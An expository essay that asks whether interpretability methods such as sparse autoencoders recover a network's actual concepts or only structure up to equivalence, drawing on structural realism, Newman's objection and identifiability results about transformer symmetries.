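# Can interpretability recover a model's actual concepts, or only structure up to equivalence?

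## What would it mean to recover a model's concepts?

Mechanistic interpretability studies which quantities a neural network computes between its input and its output, and how those quantities produce its behaviour. Researchers usually describe their findings as concepts, such as a feature for cats or a direction for refusing harmful requests. Such a report can mean that they have found a quantity the network itself uses, or that they have found one of several descriptions that fit the network's internal numbers equally well. In the second case, a colleague using another method might describe the same numbers without mentioning cats. Philosophers of science have argued for over a century about a similar gap between knowing the structure of the unobservable world and knowing its nature, and statisticians have theorems on when data can determine a unique description.

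### Activations, features and the tools for finding them

For each input, a network computes a list of numbers at each of its layers. This list, called an activation, can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number (thousands of them in a large language model). Each entry in the list is a neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls polysemanticity. Researchers had at first hoped that each neuron would respond to only one thing.

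So researchers moved from looking for concepts in neurons to looking for them in features. A feature is a direction, a subspace or some other variable in the activations that a researcher proposes as a unit of what the model represents. The concept is what the feature is about, such as cats or the falsity of a statement. Under the survey's definition, a concept doesn't need a human name, as long as the same unit of information recurs across contexts.

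The most common guess about the form of features is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that they are directions and that an activation $h$ is a weighted sum of them:

$$h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_M a_M$$

Here each $a_i$ is the direction for a feature, and $z_i$ is the amount of that feature in the input. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon. The model's activation for this headline would be the sum of a tennis direction, a direction for each player, one for a decisive victory, and so on. In the strong version of the hypothesis, all concepts are represented this way, and in the weak version, some are. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation, since researchers have found features that no single direction captures.

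If a network has more features than dimensions, their directions cannot all be at right angles, so some must overlap. This is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in very small networks, where the features formed triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. Overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once. Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, though a widely used one.

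Three tools recur throughout this literature. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property off the model's activations, such as whether the model is about to refuse a request. An intervention changes the activations during a run. For example, a researcher can add the direction thought to represent refusal and check whether the model now refuses. A circuit is a part of the network that reproduces a chosen behaviour by itself. The standard example is a pair of attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that together continue a pattern from earlier in the prompt.

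The fourth tool needs equations. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. In the form that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use, with the symbols changed to match the sum above, an encoder turns the activation into a code $c$ and a decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation $\hat h$:

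$$c = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,c + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ makes every entry of the code zero or positive. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary directions, the candidates for the $a_i$. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second, the sum of the code's entries, pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the activation has entries. For example, Leask and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 98,304 directions on GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 entries. The loss doesn't measure whether an entry of the code corresponds to a concept. Someone names the entry after training by looking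 at the texts on which it is positive.

### What the evidence can leave open

An equivalence class is a set of descriptions that we cannot distinguish using the available evidence. A quantity is identifiable up to some kind of change if the evidence determines it except for changes of that kind. Both depend on what we can do to the system. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Position* with two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. The filings are in the same equivalence class if we can only look at them and weigh them, but not if we can also test them with a magnet.

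For activations, the usual candidates range from harmless to drastic. The list below draws on *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, and adds one row at the end.

| Permitted change | What it does | What survives it |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Renumbers the features | Everything except the numbering |
| Rescaling | Measures features in new units | Each feature's own axis; angles too, if all units change by one factor |
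| Rotation | Turns all the axes together | All distances and angles, but not which directions are the features |
| Any invertible linear map | Stretches and shears the space | Straight lines, subspaces, and whatever a linear probe could read off |
| Any one-to-one map | Bends and scrambles the space | Information only: inputs with different activations still have different ones |

Rotations include reorderings, and invertible linear maps include rotations and rescalings, but these transformations can't all be ranked from mild to severe, because rescaling and rotation affect different things. Rescaling each feature separately changes the geometry but leaves every feature findable, while a rotation keeps the geometry but loses the features. Interpretability researchers who call an SAE identifiable normally mean up to reordering and rescaling, the mildest case. They remove the freedom of scale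 by convention, fixing every dictionary direction at length one.

Researchers disagree about how much two representations can differ and still count as the same. Klabunde and colleagues describe one view, which counts them as the same if an invertible linear map connects them, because the next linear layer could undo the map without changing the network's behaviour. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argued for tolerating only rotation and uniform scaling, because linear maps differ in how they affect training, and because the looser standard makes almost any two representations equivalent when there are more neurons than test inputs. Both views treat rotation as harmless, which is reasonable for measuring how similar two networks are but much less so for identifying the concepts in them.

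The last row of the table also has practical consequences. Adding an invertible transformation after any autoencoder's encoder, and its inverse at the start of the decoder, leaves the reconstruction error unchanged. Joshi and colleagues point out that if one solution has separate coordinates for speech and music, an equally good solution mixes the two across both coordinates. An SAE is more constrained because its decoder is linear and its loss penalises dense codes. Uniqueness theorems address whether these constraints narrow the solutions enough, but the theorems hold only under certain conditions on the data and the dictionary.

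### The same points in two sets of axes

Suppose a network has two-dimensional activations built from two directions, (1, 0) for text about cats and (0, 1) for text in French. Each feature has strength 2 when present and 0 otherwise. We can also describe the same activations using axes rotated by 45 degrees, (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71).

| Sentence | Cat and French axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
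| English, about tax | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| English, about cats | (2, 0) | (1.41, −1.41) |
| French, about tax | (0, 2) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| French, about cats | (2, 2) | (2.83, 0) |

To rebuild the English cat sentence from the rotated description, we add 1.41 times the first rotated axis, which gives (1, 1), to −1.41 times the second, which gives (1, −1). The sum is (2, 0), the original point, and the other three points can be recovered exactly too. But a researcher might name the rotated axes something like "amount of cat and French material together" and "French rather than cats". Both names make sense, and reconstruction gives no reason to choose between them and the names of the original axes.

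Sparsity gives some reason to prefer the cat and French axes. Over the four sentences, they need four nonzero numbers, while the rotated axes need five. But the comparison depends on the corpus. If French sentences about cats outnumber sentences with only one of these features, the rotated axes become sparser, and a method that rewards sparsity will tend to choose them even though the network has not changed.

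The case also shows why a polysemantic neuron is weak evidence of superposition. If the network's two neurons lie along the rotated axes, the first responds equally to English cats and French tax. It is polysemantic, but there is no superposition, because the two features fit at right angles in two dimensions. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* makes this distinction, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines superposition by the directions of features, not by the responses of neurons. That definition presupposes that the directions are already known, as they can be in a toy model.

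The rest of the network could settle the matter. Suppose a later neuron computes max(0, French − 1). In the rotated coordinates u and v, the same function is max(0, 0.71u + 0.71v − 1), and its output is identical. But an intervention can distinguish the two descriptions. Moving a French sentence a little along the cat direction leaves the neuron's value unchanged, while moving it along either rotated axis changes that value. This test supports only the French coordinate. For the cat coordinate to have the same support, some other neuron would have to depend on it alone.

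The question has a more direct answer in some layers, which apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. The coordinate axes there form a privileged basis, because rotating them would change what the network computes. Researchers often train SAEs on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. Barez and colleagues find no such nonlinear function there.

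### Variable, relations, content

"Recovering a concept" can mean at least three things, and published claims slide between them.

Recovering a concept can mean finding the variable that the network computes with. In the toy case this is the French coordinate, because a later neuron depends on it. A successful probe does not establish that the network uses the variable it detects. Joshi and colleagues cite experiments in which probes learned even randomly assigned labels, and others in which how easily a property could be read off the activations did not track how much the network's task depended on it. In their running example, a probe that predicts refusal shows that refusal is decodable at that layer, and an intervention there that produces refusal shows that the layer can be used to cause it, under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that this is *the* refusal mechanism, since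 other mechanisms may also produce refusal.

A more modest aim is to find the relations among the variables, such as whether activations for cats lie nearer to those for dogs than to those for tax, or whether one variable feeds into another. Rotation preserves these distances, so this aim requires less evidence. Joshi and colleagues argue that it is also the aim that identifiability results fit best. Such results recover what stays constant across an equivalence class, much as Cartesian and polar coordinates describe the same geometry. But it is doubtful that knowing only the relations amounts to knowing anything in particular, a problem philosophers call Newman's objection.

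Recovering a concept can also mean finding out what the variable is about. Even if the French coordinate has passed every causal test, it may be about French, accented letters, or a readership in France. On a corpus where these always occur together, one coordinate tracks all three. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation both predict the concept and causally affect its expression, and here the activation could predict all three candidates. More varied text would separate some of them, but theories of content differ on what would make one of the remaining candidates the right answer.

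In practice, people can achieve one of these aims without the other. An engineer can know which direction a later layer depends on without knowing what it represents. Someone who trains a probe on labelled French text starts with a label for the direction they find, but the network may never use that direction.

### Real features, or products of the method?

Peng and colleagues make the clearest case that networks have features to discover. They postulate "atomic" features, a fixed list from which the network builds every activation, and prove that under their assumptions only one efficient list exists, ignoring order. They acknowledge that such a strong conclusion might count against the postulate. SAEs that differ only in their random starting point learn different features, and a broad feature in a small SAE often splits into narrower ones in a larger SAE. They reply that an SAE of limited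 size first learns the atomic features most prevalent in its data, so SAEs that disagree may each have learned part of the same list. They compare this to human languages, which differ enormously in vocabulary but nearly all have words for "knee", "red" and "to drink".

Leask and colleagues expect the method to contribute much more. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further, and they doubt that SAEs find one. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can have six entries, one for each colour and shape, with two active for a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine, one for each combination, with only one active. The sparsity penalty favours the larger SAE. They similarly found that an SAE direction for Einstein in GPT-2 broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among other parts.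 They suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, and are unsure whether canonical units exist.

The blue square example is a better argument against SAEs than against real features, because it assumes that the network has six real features. It shows that a feature can be sparse and easy to name but still be a product of the dictionary's size. Barez and colleagues cautiously advise researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition. Theory does not yet support a stronger claim for language models in general. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that no general theorem shows that recovered features are the unique and complete set of a model's features.

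We can't check the answer directly either, because nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to compare it against. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) therefore studies whether independent training runs return the same dictionary and the same codes up to order and sign. A method that fails this test cannot be reliably recovering the true concepts. Passing is weaker evidence, because a method can return the same wrong answer on every run. In the example of the cats and the French sentences, if most of the corpus is either French and about cats or English and about tax, and the other two combinations are equally rare, principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which points spread out most, will return the 45-degree axes on every run, even though the later neuron still depends on French alone.

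## What do philosophers conclude about knowing only structure?

Structural realism is the view that science can know the structure of the unobservable world but not its nature. John Worrall proposed the modern version in 1989 to reconcile two arguments. The first is that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. The second is that scientists later gave up the central entities of many successful theories, such as caloric, a fluid that physicists once identified with heat, so we have little reason to expect that today's entities will survive.

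### From the ether to structural realism

Worrall's main case comes from optics. In the nineteenth century Augustin Fresnel treated light as vibrations in an elastic solid, the ether, and derived equations that predicted light's behaviour very well. James Clerk Maxwell's later theory replaced the solid with an electromagnetic field, but Fresnel's equations reappear in it unchanged. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about its structure, which would explain why his predictions succeeded.

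The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) adds a case from chemistry. Chemists once believed that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist. They also classed burning, breathing and the calcination of metals as one kind of process, and the smelting of ore as its reverse. The oxygen theory dropped phlogiston but kept that classification.

It is less clear how typical such cases are. *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism* (Frigg and Votsis, 2011), a survey of the debate, reports that Worrall accepts that equations rarely survive intact. More often the old equations return as a limiting case of the new, as Newton's equation of motion does in general relativity. Michael Redhead, who supports structural realism, doubts that this is always continuity of structure, because the order in which two quantities are multiplied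 can matter in quantum mechanics but no longer does in the classical limit. Stathis Psillos objects instead that more than structure survived. For example, Fresnel also relied on the conservation of energy, and Maxwell kept it.

Bertrand Russell had reached a similar view much earlier. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) and *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), he held that we know our own perceptions directly and the objects that cause them only by inference. He assumed that different perceptions have different causes, and that the relations among perceptions mirror the relations among their causes. If one patch of colour looks darker than a second, and the second looks darker than a third, we can infer that their causes also stand in some transitive relation, but we can't infer which relation it is.

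A structure here is a set of objects together with some relations, where a relation is just the list of the objects it holds between. Three people ordered by height and three books ordered by price have the same structure, because we can match the people to the books one to one so that the orderings agree. Philosophers call such structures isomorphic. Even a complete list doesn't settle what a relation or property means. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" apply to the same animals but mean different things. Similarly, one coordinate in a network can track both French and accented letters if the two always occur together.

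Structural realists disagree about why we know only structure. On the epistemic form of the view, which Worrall defends, unobservable things may well have a nature, but we can't know it. On the ontic form, which James Ladyman and Steven French introduced in 1998, the world fundamentally consists of structure, with no hidden nature behind it. The epistemic form comes in degrees. On a mild version, we can know how unobservable things are related but not the things themselves. On Russell's version, we can't know even the relations, only their logical properties, such as whether they are symmetric.

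### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman reviewed Russell's book in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). He took Russell to be claiming that some relation, about which we know nothing else, gives the external world a certain structure. Newman replied that any collection of things has that structure, "provided there are the right number of them".

For any four objects, say a spoon, a glacier, a trumpet and a moth, there is a relation that arranges them in a line. We can construct one by starting with the numbers 1 to 4. In a line, 1 comes before 2, 3 and 4, 2 comes before 3 and 4, and 3 comes before 4, which makes six pairs. We then match each number with a different object in any way we like, for instance 1 with the spoon and 2 with the glacier, and replace the numbers in the pairs with their objects. The resulting list of pairs is a relation that arranges the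 four objects in a line. The same steps work for any other pattern.

| Pattern | A relation on a, b, c and d that has it |
|---|---|
| Line | (a, b), (a, c), (a, d), (b, c), (b, d), (c, d) |
| Ring | (a, b), (b, c), (c, d), (d, a) |
| Star | (a, b), (a, c), (a, d) |
| Two couples | (a, b), (b, a), (c, d), (d, c) |

A relation on four objects can be written as a list of ordered pairs. There are 16 possible pairs, counting each object paired with itself, and each pair is either on the list or not, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, relations. Of these, 24 arrange the objects in a line. Since all of these relations exist, the claim that some relation arranges the objects in a line could be false only if there weren't four objects, so we learn only the number of objects from it.

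This seems like a cheat, because nothing in the world connects the spoon to the glacier. Newman distinguished real relations from "fictional" ones that consist only of a list. But someone who knows only a relation's pattern can't tell which kind it is. Newman thought that only a relation's importance could mark it as real, but he found it absurd to treat importance as a basic notion that needs no explanation.

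Russell wrote to Newman soon afterwards. On Frigg and Votsis's reading, he accepted the objection but said that he had never really held the pure view, because he had also assumed that perceptions are continuous in space and time with their causes. Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the published letter, so what Russell conceded is open to dispute.

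### The Ramsey sentence

Modern structural realists often state their view using a device from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. We start with a theory $T$ and divide its terms into those for observable things, $Q_1, \dots, Q_n$, and those for unobservable things, $P_1, \dots, P_m$. We then replace each unobservable term with a variable and put "there exists" in front:

$$T_R = \exists X_1 \dots \exists X_m \; T(X_1, \dots, X_m, Q_1, \dots, Q_n)$$

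A theory's Ramsey sentence has the same observable consequences as the theory. It still implies that unobservable properties and relations exist, but it does not identify them. Worrall and others take it to capture everything we can know from a theory.

The philosopher Grover Maxwell gave a small example. Let the theory be that if anything is a radium atom and decays, there is a click in a nearby Geiger counter:

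$$\forall x\,[(P_1x \wedge P_2x) \rightarrow \exists y\,Qy]$$

Its Ramsey sentence is

$$\exists X_1 \exists X_2 \forall x\,[(X_1x \wedge X_2x) \rightarrow \exists y\,Qy]$$

In words, there are two properties such that if anything has both, there is a click. The original theory would be false if a radium atom decayed and no counter clicked. The Ramsey sentence would still be true, because we can let $X_1$ be a property that nothing has.

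Longer theories face the same problem, though they are harder to satisfy. In 1985 William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman applied Newman's argument to Ramsey sentences in general. They argued that if a theory is consistent and all its observable consequences are true, its Ramsey sentence is true as a matter of mathematics, given enough objects. If we know only structure, they wrote, "only cardinality questions are open to discovery", meaning questions about how many things a set contains.

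In 2004 Ketland, in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, corrected and proved this result. Call any arrangement of objects and relations that makes a theory true a model of the theory. Ketland's theorem is that a Ramsey sentence is true exactly when the theory has a model that meets two conditions:

- its observable part is isomorphic to the observable part of the world (the model is "empirically correct")
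- its unobservable part contains as many objects as the unobservable part of the world.

The proof repeats what we did with the spoon and the glacier. Given such a model, we match its unobservable objects one to one with the world's, then copy the model's relations onto the world's objects. The copied relations make the Ramsey sentence true, whether or not they are the ones physicists had in mind.

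Demopoulos and Friedman counted a theory as right about the observable world if all its observable consequences are true. Ketland argues that this condition is slightly too weak. His counterexample, from mathematical logic, is a theory whose theorems about arithmetic are all true although none of its models contains just the ordinary numbers. Frigg and Votsis warn against a related mistake, thinking that a Ramsey sentence must be true whenever its observable part is true and there are enough objects. The theory must also have a model that fits both the observable facts and the number of objects. For example, a theory on which the hidden objects all come in pairs can't be true of an odd number of them, though it doesn't require one particular number, since any even number will do.

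Bas van Fraassen, a prominent critic of scientific realism, holds that accepting a theory only requires believing that it is right about observable things. Structural realists such as Worrall wanted to claim more than this, but less than the full truth of the theory. If the Ramsey sentence expresses their view, Ketland's theorem implies that they add only a claim about how many objects there are to van Fraassen's position.

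### The replies and what they cost

One reply is that only some relations count. David Lewis held that some relations are natural and others are arbitrary groupings. If "there exists a relation" means "there exists a natural relation", the list that joins the spoon to the glacier no longer makes the claim true. But we then need to know which relations are natural. Psillos argues that this would take knowledge that goes beyond structure, so the reply would contradict the view it was meant to save. Scientists' opinions about what is natural also change, sometimes drastically, and Worrall had turned to structure to avoid such changes.

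Causes can also help pick out the intended relations. Votsis defends Russell by pointing out that Russell meant the particular relations that cause the ones we perceive, not just any relations with the right pattern. This does pick out a relation, but only if perception mirrors the relations among causes, which is the assumption Russell started with. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi propose adding phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" to the language of the Ramsey sentence. The proof then no longer works, because an arbitrary list of pairs usually won't support a law. But these phrases become part of the basic logic, and Frigg and Votsis find it unclear how to justify that.

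A second strategy keeps some of the vocabulary. We understand "larger than" from ordinary objects and can apply it to molecules too, so Pierre Cruse argues that we shouldn't replace it with a variable just because molecules are unobservable. Ketland's proof then fails, since "larger than" can no longer stand for any list we like. Peter Ainsworth showed that this gains little. We learn that unobservable things stand in certain familiar relations, but a similar theorem applies to every term we still replace, so we again know nothing about the relations that are themselves unobservable.

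Ladyman thinks the ontic form avoids the problem because it rejects the idea that a relation is a list of objects. He means "modal" structure, which includes what must happen and what would happen if things were different, as well as what does happen. This goes well beyond Worrall's original proposal, which limited what we claim to know and took no position on what the world is made of. Ainsworth proved that the objection still applies if we treat theories as families of models instead of sets of sentences, which Ladyman and French had suggested would remove it. If we claim only that one of the models is isomorphic to the world, we are again saying only that the theory is empirically correct and that the world contains a certain number of objects.

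Each reply that works adds naturalness, causation, familiar vocabulary or necessity to the bare structure. In physics, this addition is hard to justify because we have no direct access to the things we are describing.

### Why networks are different

A researcher who has a model's weights can directly read every weight and activation, change any of them and run the model again. If neuron 12 feeds neuron 40 with a weight of 0.3, the researcher knows which relation holds between the two, not just that some relation does. They can check it by changing the first neuron's activation and measuring the second's.

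This answers Newman's argument in its original form, which depends on our knowing a relation only by its pattern. In a network, we start with the relations and work out the pattern from them. We don't need to assume that our perceptions mirror anything hidden, or to have a theory of naturalness to tell a connection between two neurons from an arbitrary list of pairs. In Ramsey's terms, the weights and activations are all observable, so there are no theoretical terms to replace with variables. Van Fraassen's standard also becomes much more demanding, because a theory of the network that is right about everything observable has to be right about every weight and activation.

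But we can't simply read off features, because researchers have to propose them. A typical finding is that *some* set of variables in a layer is related in the way a proposed algorithm requires. "Some" applies to the variables, while the relations come from the network.

The earlier example of cats and French shows what this leaves open. The layer has four possible activations, and we want two yes-or-no variables that together tell them apart.

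| Sentence | French? | About cats? | Both or neither? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, about tax | no | no | yes |
| English, about cats | no | yes | no |
| French, about tax | yes | no | no |
| French, about cats | yes | yes | yes |

Any two of the three columns determine the third. The later neuron in that example depends on French alone, which is a reason to include the French column, but not to prefer "about cats" to "both or neither" as the other column. Each is a real property of the activations, and a researcher can intervene on either.

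The linear representation hypothesis would settle the choice. "About cats" corresponds to a direction in the activations, while "both or neither" does not, because no straight line separates its two yes points from its two no points. Like Lewis's appeal to naturalness, the hypothesis rules out candidates that fit the data but seem contrived. It has better support than naturalness, because the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, so a single neuron there can respond only to cats but cannot respond only to "both or neither". However, two neurons and one more layer can compute "both or neither". If the model's answers depended on whether a sentence had both features or neither, a researcher who allowed only directions at this layer would have excluded the variable that mattered.

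Roman Frigg argues that a physical object can have several structures that aren't isomorphic, depending on how we divide it up, so it's hard to say which one a realist should believe in. Frigg and Votsis consider the answer that each perspective has one true structure, though they wonder whether this still counts as realism. This answer is more attractive for neural networks, because a description in terms of neurons and one in terms of features can both be correct, and we can calculate one from the other. But it doesn't help us choose between two rival sets of features, because both describe the network from the same perspective.

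Later sections discuss triviality arguments about computation, which concern how much freedom remains if any function of the activations can count as a variable. They also discuss whether any of this determines what a variable is about.

### How interpretability researchers have used these ideas

The two literatures have few explicit links, all recent. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, asked which structuralist position machine-learning researchers implicitly hold. Culcu classified papers using a decision tree, with questions such as whether a paper treats structure as discovered or as imposed by the network's design and training. Culcu placed three papers under "structural idealism", the view that people impose structure on experience to organise it, two under other structuralist positions, and none under structural realism.

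However, the study covered only five papers, and one person classified them all. Culcu acknowledges both limits, and also that the selection favoured papers that were easy to follow without specialist knowledge. The coding is also open to question. One paper counted as idealist partly because its author, Zachary Lipton, writes that people want interpretability when a model's formal objective doesn't match their real goals. Someone who thinks that networks contain real features could agree, because the remark is about why people want explanations. The study offers a way of classifying papers but is poor evidence about the field. The theory of atomic features described earlier is a clear example of the realism that Culcu didn't find.

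Joshi and colleagues connect identifiability to structural realism more substantially in a philosophical appendix. Identifiability theorems usually assume that a fixed set of true hidden factors produced the data, and prove that a method recovers those factors up to reordering and rescaling. Joshi and colleagues call this picture Platonic, after Plato's eternal forms. They think structural realism suits the theorems better, because the theorems guarantee recovery only of what all equivalent solutions share. The true factors can then be a convenient way to state the result, without anyone having to believe they exist.

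One proposal replaces the true factors with affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's word for the actions that an environment makes possible for a particular animal. In interpretability, the affordances are what a researcher can do to a model, such as vary its prompts, overwrite its activations, steer its learned features or edit its weights. Two representations that behave identically under all of these count as equivalent. For example, if the sentiment of the available texts changes only when their topic does, no method can separate a sentiment variable from a topic variable using those texts. Adding texts in which only one changes can make it possible to separate them.

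The appendix doesn't mention Newman, but his objection has limited force against it. A method that recovers variables from a network also supplies the function that computes them from the activations, so we know which variables have the structure, not merely that some do. The position is therefore closer to Cruse's, which keeps part of the vocabulary interpreted, than to Russell's. It is also less realist than the comparison with Worrall suggests, and van Fraassen could accept most of it. Worrall thought Fresnel's equations describe how light really is, whereas Joshi and colleagues claim only that a structure accounts for everything the available interactions can reveal, and they deliberately leave open what underlies it.

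The closest philosophical match for interventions comes from the science of consciousness. *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science* (Kleiner, 2024) points out that researchers often claim that conscious experience has some mathematical structure, such as a space in which similar colours lie close together. We can say which experiences we mean when the claim is about people, but we can't rely on a shared language to do this for other animals or language models, so the claim is left with only the abstract structure and Newman's objection applies in full. Kleiner's main example is integrated information theory, which can be used to calculate a complicated structure for any physical system but not to identify what in the system's experience corresponds to it.

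David Chalmers thinks any solution has to add something beyond logic, and he favours naturalness. Kleiner instead proposes a stricter definition. A structure belongs to experience only if some real property of experience persists under every change that preserves the structure and disappears under every other change. For example, if the structure is a similarity relation between colours, the felt similarity has to survive every change of colours that keeps them equally similar, and no other change. A list of pairs made up for the purpose fails this test because no real property of experience persists and disappears with it. Kleiner suggests that the same definition might work outside the study of consciousness, with experiments providing the changes, but leaves this open.

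The test identifies a structure by the rearrangements that leave it unchanged, so it doesn't work for structures that have none. The ring of four objects stays the same if every object moves one place along. In the line of four, any rearrangement breaks the order, so the test can't distinguish one line from another, and Kleiner's definition excludes such relations. A trained network usually resembles the line. Its weights are nearly all different, so swapping two neurons while leaving the weights in place almost always changes the pattern of connections. Interpretability researchers therefore can't use the test in its current form on a whole network. They need it less than consciousness researchers do, because they can name the neurons they change, but they still have to decide which combinations of those neurons to treat as variables.

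## How far does a network's behaviour fix its internal representation?

Networks with very different weights can produce exactly the same outputs. For example, it is easy to construct two networks that always behave alike, even though the directions representing cats and French are perpendicular in one and nearly parallel in the other. The angle between those directions therefore can't by itself explain anything that either network does.

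### Changes that leave every output the same

Consider a layer in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, replaces it with zero if it is negative (a function known as ReLU), and passes the result on:

$$y = V\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$$

Each row of $W$ holds one neuron's input weights, and the matching column of $V$ holds its output weights. If we swap two rows of $W$ and the same two columns of $V$, then $y$ is a sum of the same terms in a different order. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) gives this as a simple case of a change to a network's parameters that doesn't change its function. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings.

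We can also rescale a neuron without changing the network's output. Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$, multiplying the neuron's input weights by $c$ and dividing its output weights by $c$ leaves its contribution to the next layer the same. For example, a neuron with activation 3 and output weight 4 contributes 12. With $c = 10$, its activation is 30 and its output weight is 0.4, so it still contributes 12. Comparing how active two neurons are therefore means little unless we also look at their output weights.

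Neither change mixes neurons together, but the residual stream allows this too. Each layer of a transformer reads the stream $x$ through one matrix and writes its result back through another. Let $R$ be a rotation, so that its transpose $R^\top$ undoes it. We replace every writing matrix $W_{\text{write}}$ with $R\,W_{\text{write}}$ and every reading matrix $W_{\text{read}}$ with $W_{\text{read}}R^\top$. The stream now holds $Rx$ instead of $x$, but each layer receives

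$$(W_{\text{read}}R^\top)(Rx) = W_{\text{read}}\,x,$$

which is what it received before.

The algebra would work for any invertible matrix, with its inverse in place of $R^\top$. However, transformers usually rescale the stream to a standard length before each layer uses it, and a general linear map changes lengths unevenly. LayerNorm, the usual method, also subtracts the average of the coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, and both steps depend on the axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, removed that dependence from a 200-million-parameter model, which performed as well as before. Randomly rotating the trained model then raised its test loss of about 3.02 by far less than the loss varies between training runs.

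Attention heads have even more freedom. A head weights earlier tokens by the dot products between a "query" vector and the tokens' "key" vectors. In ordinary attention, these dot products stay the same if we apply any invertible linear map to the queries and its inverse transpose to the keys. Rotary position encoding, which many language models use, reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) discusses a practical example, KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the cosines between them. KeyDiff can discard different tokens for two sets of weights that give identical outputs.

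### What makes some axes special

A ReLU layer's activations can't be rotated freely without changing what the layer computes, because its axes form a privileged basis. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). But a privileged axis needn't represent a single concept. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) lists studies that found neurons representing single concepts and others that found no alignment, though its overall reading is that networks have at least some tendency to align concepts with neurons.

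Nothing in the residual stream acts on coordinates in this way, apart from the small effects of LayerNorm. But Tim Dettmers had found that a few of its coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In Elhage and colleagues' model, a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280. This is surprising because a feature that points in a random direction should be spread thinly over all of them. Elhage and colleagues also measured the activations' kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are more common. Random directions should give about 3. The model's kurtosis was far higher, and fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the activations.

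The outliers persisted without LayerNorm's axis-dependent steps. To test whether rounding errors were responsible, Elhage and colleagues trained models with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. These models learned as well as usual. The outliers disappeared from the stream but remained in the axes the layers used for computation. When every read and write had a different rotation, the outliers almost disappeared from those axes too.

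The remaining candidate was Adam, the optimiser, which normalises the update to each weight separately and so treats the axes of the weight matrices as special. Elhage and colleagues only tentatively concluded that Adam was the cause, because they hadn't trained a model without it. Caples and Neuhaus later tested this directly and described the results in a forum post. They reproduced the outliers in a small, 12-million-parameter model trained on simple stories, and found no privileged basis when they replaced Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent.

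An axis can be special because of what a network computes or only because of how it was trained. The outliers in the residual stream seem to be special only because of training, since models without them perform just as well. An outlier coordinate is a real property of a trained network, but it isn't necessarily one of the network's concepts.

### Angles at the output layer

A language model's last step turns its final activation $f(x)$ for a text $x$ into probabilities for the next token. Each token $y$ has an output vector $g(y)$, and its score is the dot product of the two vectors:

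$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

The probabilities depend on $f$ and $g$ only through these scores. We can therefore replace $f$ with $Af$, for any invertible matrix $A$, if we replace $g$ with $A^{-\top}g$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse transpose of $A$:

$$(Af)\cdot(A^{-\top}g) = f^\top A^\top A^{-\top} g = f\cdot g$$

Here is an example with $A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$.

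| | Original | Transformed |
|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| $g_2$ | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| $f$ | (2, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Score of token 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Score of token 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Cosine between $g_1$ and $g_2$ | 0 | 0.71 |

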